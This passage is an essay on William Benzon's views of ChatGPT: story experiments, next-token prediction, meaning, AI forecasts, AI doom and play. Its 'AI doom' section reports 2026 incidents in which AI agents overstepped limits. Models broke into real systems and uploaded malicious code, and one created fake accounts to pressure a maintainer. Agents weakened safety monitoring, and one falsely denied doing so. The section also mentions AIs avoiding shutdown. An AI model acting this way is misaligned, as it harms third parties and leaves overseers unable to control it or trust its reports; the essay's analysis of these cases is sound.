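Benzon also tested the limits of what ChatGPT would accept in a story. On 17 January 2023 he asked it to make Aurora a colorless green idea, a phrase from the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. ChatGPT declined, replying that such an idea has no physical properties a story could use. In another session he used more than a dozen prompts to follow the fairy-tale world of a girl named Lily and a magical fish over two generations. He then had a flying saucer land there with Gort, the robot from the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. ChatGPT identified Gort but would not continue, because Lily's story had not included science fiction.

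These refusals look like the result of an ontology that separates kinds of things that don't belong together, but other results are evidence against that. ChatGPT had already written about a robot fighting a witch in a fairy-tale kingdom, and it also wrote about William the Lazy meeting calypso-dancing space aliens. On 12 February Benzon tried the colorless green idea again, and this time ChatGPT told the story and even produced a realistic version about Chomsky's work. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to turn down certain requests, including some of the crime stories Benzon asked for, so a refusal may reflect that training instead of an ontology.

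The ChatGPT versions Benzon used are no longer available, so nobody can rerun his experiments exactly. He has said that, as far as he can tell, none of his results depends on quirks of those versions, though the colorless green idea is a clear exception.

### Predicting the next word

In February 2023 Benzon posted *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, in which he called that idea misleading at best. He was responding to a talk by the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, who had said that ChatGPT writes one word at a time without "a global plan about what's going to happen". Benzon replied that the model is trained by predicting the next word, and that this training creates a complex structure in its weights, the 175 billion numbers that determine its output. He compared a story to a jazz solo: when he improvises on "A Night in Tunisia", he does not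 know which notes he will play, but he knows how many choruses he has, and that affects his choices from the start. He thought that ChatGPT likewise has the whole five-part course of a story "in place" when it writes "Once upon a time". He called this course a story trajectory and pictured it as a valley that the model enters at one end and leaves at the other.

The LessWrong readers who answered *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* mostly disagreed with him. Several pointed out that the model carries nothing from one token to the next except the text. If it has a plan at "Once upon a", it must work out that plan again at "Once upon a time". In practice the software stores intermediate results to save time, but the outcome is the same. Another reader asked what would happen if a person wrote the first half of a typical ChatGPT story and ChatGPT finished it. Presumably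 the usual plot would follow, although the model had not planned the beginning. Benzon answered that ChatGPT would have read the beginning and could complete the story according to its own plan.

A third reader proposed a thought experiment in which a user tells ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 and say "Ready", then asks yes-or-no questions about the number. The reader believed that no number exists when ChatGPT says "Ready", and that different questions could lead to different numbers. The reader therefore asked why an ending should exist when ChatGPT writes "Once upon a time". Someone else suggested that a story is different because the model writes it through to the end without further input. Benzon said that the plan was "smeared" through the weights. When the reader asked whether the number was smeared through them too, Benzon replied that lots of things were.

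That reply confuses general knowledge of how stories go with a plan for one particular story. The weights are the same for every prompt, so they can hold the general knowledge but not the plan. If there is a plan, it has to be in the activations, the temporary values the model computes from the text so far.

One commenter brought up the chain rule of probability, which clears away much of the puzzle. For a text of *n* words,

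P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of the whole text, and each factor on the right is the probability of a word given all the words before it. If a collection has 70 happy stories and 30 sad ones, drawing complete stories at random gives the same mixture as building each story by choosing every word as often as it follows the preceding words in the collection. So Wolfram cannot conclude that there is no overall structure just because the text is produced one word at a time. Benzon also cannot infer a plan from a well-formed story, since accurate enough predictions would produce the same story. Stories alone cannot show what a network has to compute to make predictions that accurate.

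Benzon conceded that the process is "purely next token prediction", but added that each cycle in effect reassembles the plan. He still objected to the phrase, because readers who see it next to "stochastic parrot" will imagine someone throwing darts at a dictionary. He thought it was about as informative as saying that a laptop moves data between its processor and its memory. One reader countered that the phrase does explain why a model answers better when it writes out its reasoning first. Benzon's complaint has since become common. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* treats the claim that AIs only predict the next word in much the same way, and *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token training with the theory that the brain organizes itself by predicting its sensory input.

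Better evidence on planning comes from examining models' internal activations. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit". This is planning in a fairly ordinary sense, and it fits Benzon's revised view that the model reassembles a plan as it goes. But the plan covered a single line of verse, and a five-part plot is much larger. Showing that a model has such a plot in place at "Once upon a time" would take the same kind of intervention on a whole story.

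### Three levels

Less than two weeks after the exchange began, Benzon made a more definite proposal in *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering*. At each step, an LLM has a probability distribution over possible next tokens. He conjectured that in a story these distributions are nested, so that the story as a whole sets a wide range of possibilities, each segment sets a narrower range within it, and each sentence sets a still narrower one.

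He illustrated this on LessWrong with the opening of the Aurora story. The first three sentences introduce the princess, her kindness, her hair and her voice, all in words suited to describing her. The fourth begins "One day, a terrible dragon", and a different set of words becomes likely. The step from "voice" to "One" moves the model to the next segment, while the step from "golden" to "hair" stays inside a sentence. The model predicts a token in both cases, but Benzon held that the context differs. By then he was calling those changes of context the "plan".

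Researchers could test this on any model that outputs its probabilities. If Benzon is right, the distribution should shift more at the start of a new segment than at the start of an ordinary sentence. He did not run that test, although he raises the question of a quantitative model in his paper. Even a clear result would not show whether the model has separate mechanisms for sentences and episodes. Stories written by people have both, so any system that predicts those stories well will show the same pattern.

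Benzon argues that researchers who look inside an LLM also need a good description of the texts it produces. He borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which someone finds a strange contraption in an antique shop. A good mechanic could work out how every lever moves and still not understand the device until someone explains that it pits olives. This is the best argument for Benzon's method, and it needs less support from the stories than his conjectures do.

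### Memory and meaning

In a later working paper that sums up his research on ChatGPT, Benzon argues that an LLM is an associative memory. Such a memory finds an item from part of its content, as a few notes can bring back a whole tune, whereas a computer normally finds an item by its address. Researchers in the 1960s studied associative memories in connection with holograms, in which every region of the plate carries information about the whole image. The idea appealed to Benzon partly because he and Hays had used it in 1988 for the recognition of whole patterns.

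The comparison with a hologram is partly plausible. A phrase from a famous speech will often prompt an LLM to produce the lines that follow, and no single weight contains those lines. But many kinds of neural network can complete a pattern, so this recall doesn't show that LLMs resemble holograms in particular. Induction heads are evidence against the comparison because they sit at specific places in a network, whereas a hologram would spread the information much more evenly.

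In the same paper, Benzon divides meaning into three components. Intention belongs to the relationship between the people talking. Relationality is a concept's relations to other concepts, and adhesion is its tie to the physical world. In the Buffalo model, relationality is the network and adhesion is the layer of perception and action beneath it. Benzon holds that a chatbot has only relationality, because it does not relate to its users as people relate to one another and has no access to the physical world. An LLM can connect "dog" with "animal", "bark" and "liver" without having encountered a dog. He adds that a system without access to the world cannot distinguish truth from confabulation, meaning plausible invention.

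His own practice is a good counterexample to the last step. When he asked ChatGPT for true stories, he got the pilot Sully Sullenberger and the education activist Malala Yousafzai, along with people he had never heard of. He looked up the unfamiliar ones on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. Perception would settle whether there is a dog in the kitchen, but it is little help with facts about strangers, such as who landed a plane on the Hudson in 2009. People establish most of these facts as he did, by checking one text against another.

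The claim that adhesion is absent also fits the ChatGPT of early 2023, which handled only text, better than it fits models that take in images or control robots. Images give a model something like the configurations on which Hays based nouns. A robot that compares the position of its gripper with that of a cup, and moves until the two match, is running the kind of feedback loop that Powers described. If a language model set that goal from the words "pick up the cup", the word "cup" is tied to perception and action. Adhesion, as Benzon defines it, requires contact with the world and not a motive, so the robot doesn't need to want the cup for anything. It seems fairer to treat adhesion as a matter of degree, which such a model might have for "cup" and still lack for "thirst".

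## Where does he think AI is going, and does he think it dangerous?

Benzon was writing about AI's lack of connection to the physical world in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. His working paper *GPT-3 Waterloo or Rubicon Here be Dragons* (2020) began as a comment on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog. A reader had suggested to Cowen that future textbooks might date the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to 2020 or 2021. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, and Benzon thought it had little use except as "a hook on which to hang dreams, anxieties, and fears". He took GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, much more seriously. He called it a Rubicon because he saw no way back to the time before it, but he thought it could also prove to be the field's Waterloo, a decisive defeat.

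### From the cliff to the monoculture

The defeat would come if researchers carried on without asking what language and the mind are. Benzon feared that they would walk off a cliff, as he thought researchers in machine translation had done in the mid-1960s and those in symbolic computing in the mid-1980s, but he said this was avoidable. Hays had experienced the first of those failures himself, when the funding for translation collapsed. Much of common sense depends on the physical world, and GPT-3 had no body and none of the evolutionary history that prepares an infant to learn about its surroundings. Benzon compared it to a brain in a vat. He wanted to give such systems mental models like those in the old symbolic programs, so that they could do more than react to prompts.

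His evidence about the researchers was thin. He acknowledged that he had read only a small part of what people had written about these models, and said that nothing he had read showed any interest in the nature of language or mind.

In *Aye Aye, Cap'n!*, his December 2023 column for 3 Quarks Daily about the whaling voyage, he turned the warning into advice for investors. He used the analogy again in *Chapter Outline* (2025), a plan for a book about AI and play. The captain and crew are expert sailors with a ship of the best design, but they have never rounded Cape Horn into the Pacific, where the whales are. Benzon thinks AI experts likewise know their machines very well but make confident statements about human intelligence, which they have hardly studied.

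He later acknowledged that the evidence in the column was anecdotal and rested on two people, the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. In June 2026 he reposted more systematic evidence, a 2019 citation analysis by M. R. Frank and colleagues. AI papers cited psychology most in the mid-1960s and then less and less until 1990, while their citations of mathematics rose. Benzon took this as a sign of how the field had narrowed in the wake of ChatGPT, but the decline had ended three decades before ChatGPT existed. The figures support his older complaint that AI researchers don't read much psychology. They don't cover interpretability research, in which some of those researchers now study how their own models work.

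The analogy also has a weakness that more evidence would not fix. A captain who knows nothing about whales comes home with an empty hold, but AI companies have been selling systems that do useful work. The captain's ignorance matters to an investor only if it keeps the ship from finding whales, and engineers can sometimes build a thing without understanding its natural counterpart, as they did with aeroplanes and birds.

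By 2026 Benzon was giving the engineers full credit. His March essay is called *The Paradox of Contemporary AI: Engineering Success and Institutional Failure*. A short version on his blog about three weeks earlier had "intellectual success" in place of "engineering success", and the change fits his view that the systems work although nobody has a good theory of why. The failure is what he calls a monoculture. After ChatGPT, the industry put its money and talent into ever larger versions of one kind of neural network, the transformer, and into the data centres to run them. He blames institutions rather than particular people. He made much the same case in *The Shock and the Narrowing*, the essay Claude wrote for him.

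*Chapter Outline* explains how he thinks it happened. Firms under pressure to show quarterly profits are good at developing ideas but poor at finding new ones. New ideas came from universities and from corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs, where people could explore without a product in mind. Benzon traces today's machine learning to such research. When ChatGPT succeeded, companies assumed they already had all the basic ideas they needed, and exploratory research began to decline.

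Since 2020, Benzon's warning has changed from a fall to stagnation. The new warning is more plausible, since the fall did not come, but it is also harder to test, because AI could improve for years and Benzon could still hold that a different approach would have taken it further.

He expects the different approach to take a long time. In *Brave New World* (2026), a post of 19 March, he compares AI to the European discovery of the Americas. Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492, and Lewis and Clark crossed North America to the Pacific only in 1805. Benzon likens the arrival of GPT-3 to Columbus's landfall, though he dates it to late 2022, which is when ChatGPT appeared. He does not think exploring the new territory will take three centuries, but he is thinking of "30 years or more, not one or two bright ideas away". He had also looked 30 years ahead in January, when he had Claude write *AI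 for the Next 30 Years* (2026) about four kinds of research he wanted people to pursue.

The post also includes a response from ChatGPT that calls 30 years historically typical. As examples, the response lists digital computing as taking about 50 years to mature and molecular biology as taking about 40. Benzon had just given ChatGPT his own figure, which may have led it to produce examples in support.

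### Yevick's distinction

Benzon bases his case for other architectures largely on *Holographic or Fourier Logic*, a 1975 paper by Miriam Yevick that he and Hays had drawn on in 1988. Yevick distinguished simple objects, which suit symbolic processing, from complex ones, which suit neural networks. Benzon applied this distinction to the history of AI in *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence*.

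AI's founders treated chess as a model problem. Chess has 64 squares, fixed rules and a definite result, so a program can search through the possible moves and score the positions they lead to. Language has no such limits, because people use it to talk about anything in the world, and most things have irregular shapes and vague boundaries. Benzon set out to show that chess still misleads AI researchers. He gave that up because the difference between chess and language is so obvious that he could not see how anyone would miss it, and he decided that computation itself was to blame.

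Benzon thinks AI researchers have assumed that the principles of computing are also the principles of intelligence. The theory of computing describes what a machine could do with as much time and memory as it needs. But an animal has a limited brain and has to act in an unbounded world of complicated shapes, so it must fit its way of processing to whatever it is dealing with. This gives him a formal reason to care about bodies, since having a body commits a creature to those conditions. AI moved from symbols in the 1950s to neural networks in the 2010s, but he thinks researchers never recognized that each suits a different kind of object.

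He therefore wants research on systems that combine the two, and on more exotic designs. When he discussed this with ChatGPT in February, it suggested brain-like hardware, computers containing living neurons, and systems that keep learning without losing what they learned before. It estimated that $100 million would support 10 to 20 serious research groups for three to five years.

Yevick's finding concerns visual recognition, and Benzon has only sketched the argument needed to extend it to language. Even chess fits badly into a division between simple domains that suit symbols and complex domains that suit networks. Its rules are simple, but judging a position is not. The strongest chess programs now combine a search through moves with a neural network that evaluates positions, which supports using the two methods together rather than assigning them to different domains.

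### The evidence of 2026

Results from later in the year bear on several of these claims. The claim most open to challenge is in *When AI Does Math and Code* (2026), a 23 February post that Claude wrote to summarize a conversation with Benzon. It uses the mathematician Lauren Williams's three steps of research: think of a big question, break it into smaller ones, and prove the answers to those. According to the post, AI does well at the third step, where the problem is well defined and a machine can check the answer, but struggles with the first, which takes a sense of what matters.

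In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be. The theorem means that on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads of that data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

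A famous open conjecture does not come with a list of small, tractable questions, so the system must have done a good deal of Williams's second step as well as the third. That weakens any claim that AI can solve only routine problems of a type it has seen before. People still did the first step, because Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had thought of the conjecture and seen that it mattered. Benzon can also take some comfort that a neural network found the proof and Lean, a symbolic program, certified it, because he has wanted that sort of partnership since 2020.

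ARC-AGI-3 is more awkward for him. It is a set of small grid games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

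Benzon had not named this test, and he could fairly answer that a game on a grid is bounded and geometrically simple, like chess. But learning the rules of an unfamiliar world is close to what he thought existing systems could not do without fundamentally new ideas. Unless OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the transformer without saying so, they did it with existing ideas within eight months of his essay. A horizon of 30 years now looks much too long for at least some of the abilities he thought would require new ideas.

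Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. This weakens Benzon's picture of a field that only builds bigger. It does not refute his claim that the field is a monoculture, because a laboratory can greatly improve one family of networks while ignoring all the others. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

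None of these results can show that the neglected approaches would have failed, so Benzon's proposal to spend a small share of the money on them is still reasonable, though more as insurance than as the only way forward.

### AI doom

Benzon uses "AI doom" for the belief that a superintelligent AI is likely to destroy humanity. He had no patience with it in 2020, when he used one rude word to dismiss the idea that superintelligent computers would emerge from "FOOM", slang for an AI's runaway self-improvement. He has since written two columns on the subject for 3 Quarks Daily.

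In September 2022, Benzon called AI doom a millennial cult, comparing believers to religious groups that expect the end of the world. He called AGI a shibboleth, a word that shows who belongs to the group more than it describes anything. He pointed out that the history of AI has been unpredictable. He also argued that the fear comes from a particular culture, citing Japan, where people tend to regard robots with more affection than Americans do.

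The comparison with a cult may explain why some people find the belief attractive, but it does not show that the belief is false. A person can join a movement for company and still be right about the danger. The Japanese example is good evidence that fear of robots is not universal, which counts against treating that fear as simple common sense. But it does not show whether the machines are dangerous, because their behavior does not depend on whether the people around them grew up with Astro Boy.

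Benzon's best argument is that the future of AI is unpredictable. Confident forecasts about AI have a poor record, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of doom as well. This counts against anyone who claims to know that disaster is coming, but it doesn't support the conclusion that there is little to worry about. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in 2023 in reply to Tyler Cowen, who had also argued from how little anyone can foresee. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an enormous alien spaceship heading for Earth. Nobody could say what would happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. The argument also casts doubt on Benzon's own 30-year timetable, since that is a forecast about AI too.

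By September 2023 he preferred the term "counter culture" and was more generous. His main objection was now that believers in doom treat intelligence as a single quantity, like an IQ score, that a machine could have more and more of. He compared intelligence to a car's acceleration. A driver can measure acceleration as one number, but it isn't a component of the car. It results from the engine, weight, gears and tyres working together.

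This is a strong point against FOOM. If intelligence consists of many abilities, an AI that improves some of them may still be held back by the others. But the broader argument about risk requires only that a system pursue its goals well enough, in enough of the areas that matter, that people would have trouble stopping it, so it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single scale. A machine that excelled at breaking into computers and persuading people could be dangerous even if it wrote terrible poetry.

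Benzon credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, with an insight about goals. Yudkowsky argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that this would harm people as a side effect, even if the system didn't hate them. Benzon also thought that the community around Yudkowsky should be included in wider discussions of AI.

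In 2026 the question of goals became a practical one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless and found no attempt to hide it.

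The UK AI Security Institute reported a worse case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a July test with the cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it frequently said such an attack would be harmful. In October, OpenAI also described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

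These cases show capable systems pursuing a task past the limits people had meant to set, which is close to the insight that Benzon granted Yudkowsky. In the British test, a model that could recognize harm still caused some. But the models were pursuing narrow tasks that people had given them, and none was trying to take over anything. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. The incidents fall far short of human extinction, and they don't show whether AI will eventually cause it.

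Benzon has become more worried, though his concern is institutional failure. In May 2026 he wrote on his blog that he shared the American public's anxiety about AI, which he said reflected the failure he had described in March.

### *Homo ludens*

He proposes play as the answer to that failure. He takes the name *Homo ludens*, the playing human, from a 1938 book by the historian Johan Huizinga and contrasts it with *Homo economicus*, the human as worker and maximizer. In *Kisangani 2150*, a working paper from March 2025, he argues that AI will take over more and more economic production and that people will have to choose which of the two to be. *Chapter Outline* explains that the choice is urgent because Western institutions fit *Homo economicus* so tightly that people find the meaning of their lives in their jobs. A universal basic income might keep the unemployed fed, but he thinks many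 would still despair.

By play he means exploring without a fixed goal, so a scientist or a jazz musician can be playing while hard at work. The idea connects his hopes for society with his complaint about AI research, since the exploratory work he says companies have neglected is play in this sense. *Two Ways to Use AI*, a blog post from February 2026, applies the same contrast to universities. Scholars can use an LLM to produce literature reviews and journal articles faster, adding to a literature that few people read. Or they can ask it for work from any field on, say, how a child's movements relate to its capacity for symbols, and find connections that specialists in one department would miss.

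*Chapter Outline* describes a much stranger distant future, in which every child receives an AI companion at about the age of walking. The companion stays for life, and as the child grows, the family moves it into new bodies, with a ceremony each time. The companions share what they learn with one another and depend on people for imagination and variety. Benzon had already suggested in 2020 that each child should look after an AI as if it were a pet. The last chapter of the planned book is fiction, set in the Congo basin in 2150, where a secret society of artists and musicians has been using stealth technology taken from the Marvel films to hide from the economic order.

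He offers this as a possibility, not a forecast, and it is appealing as a statement of what he values. His own decades of writing without a university post are a fair example of a life whose meaning doesn't come from a job title. But the plan doesn't explain how to get there. The story begins where Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *New York 2140* ends, after the government has nationalized the banks and raised taxes, so it assumes the money is already available. The companions are also a problem, because an AI that lives with a child for decades would have to stop when the family told it to, and the agents of 2026 did not reliably stay within the limits people had set. Benzon's hopeful future therefore depends on solving the problem that Yudkowsky's community has been worrying about.
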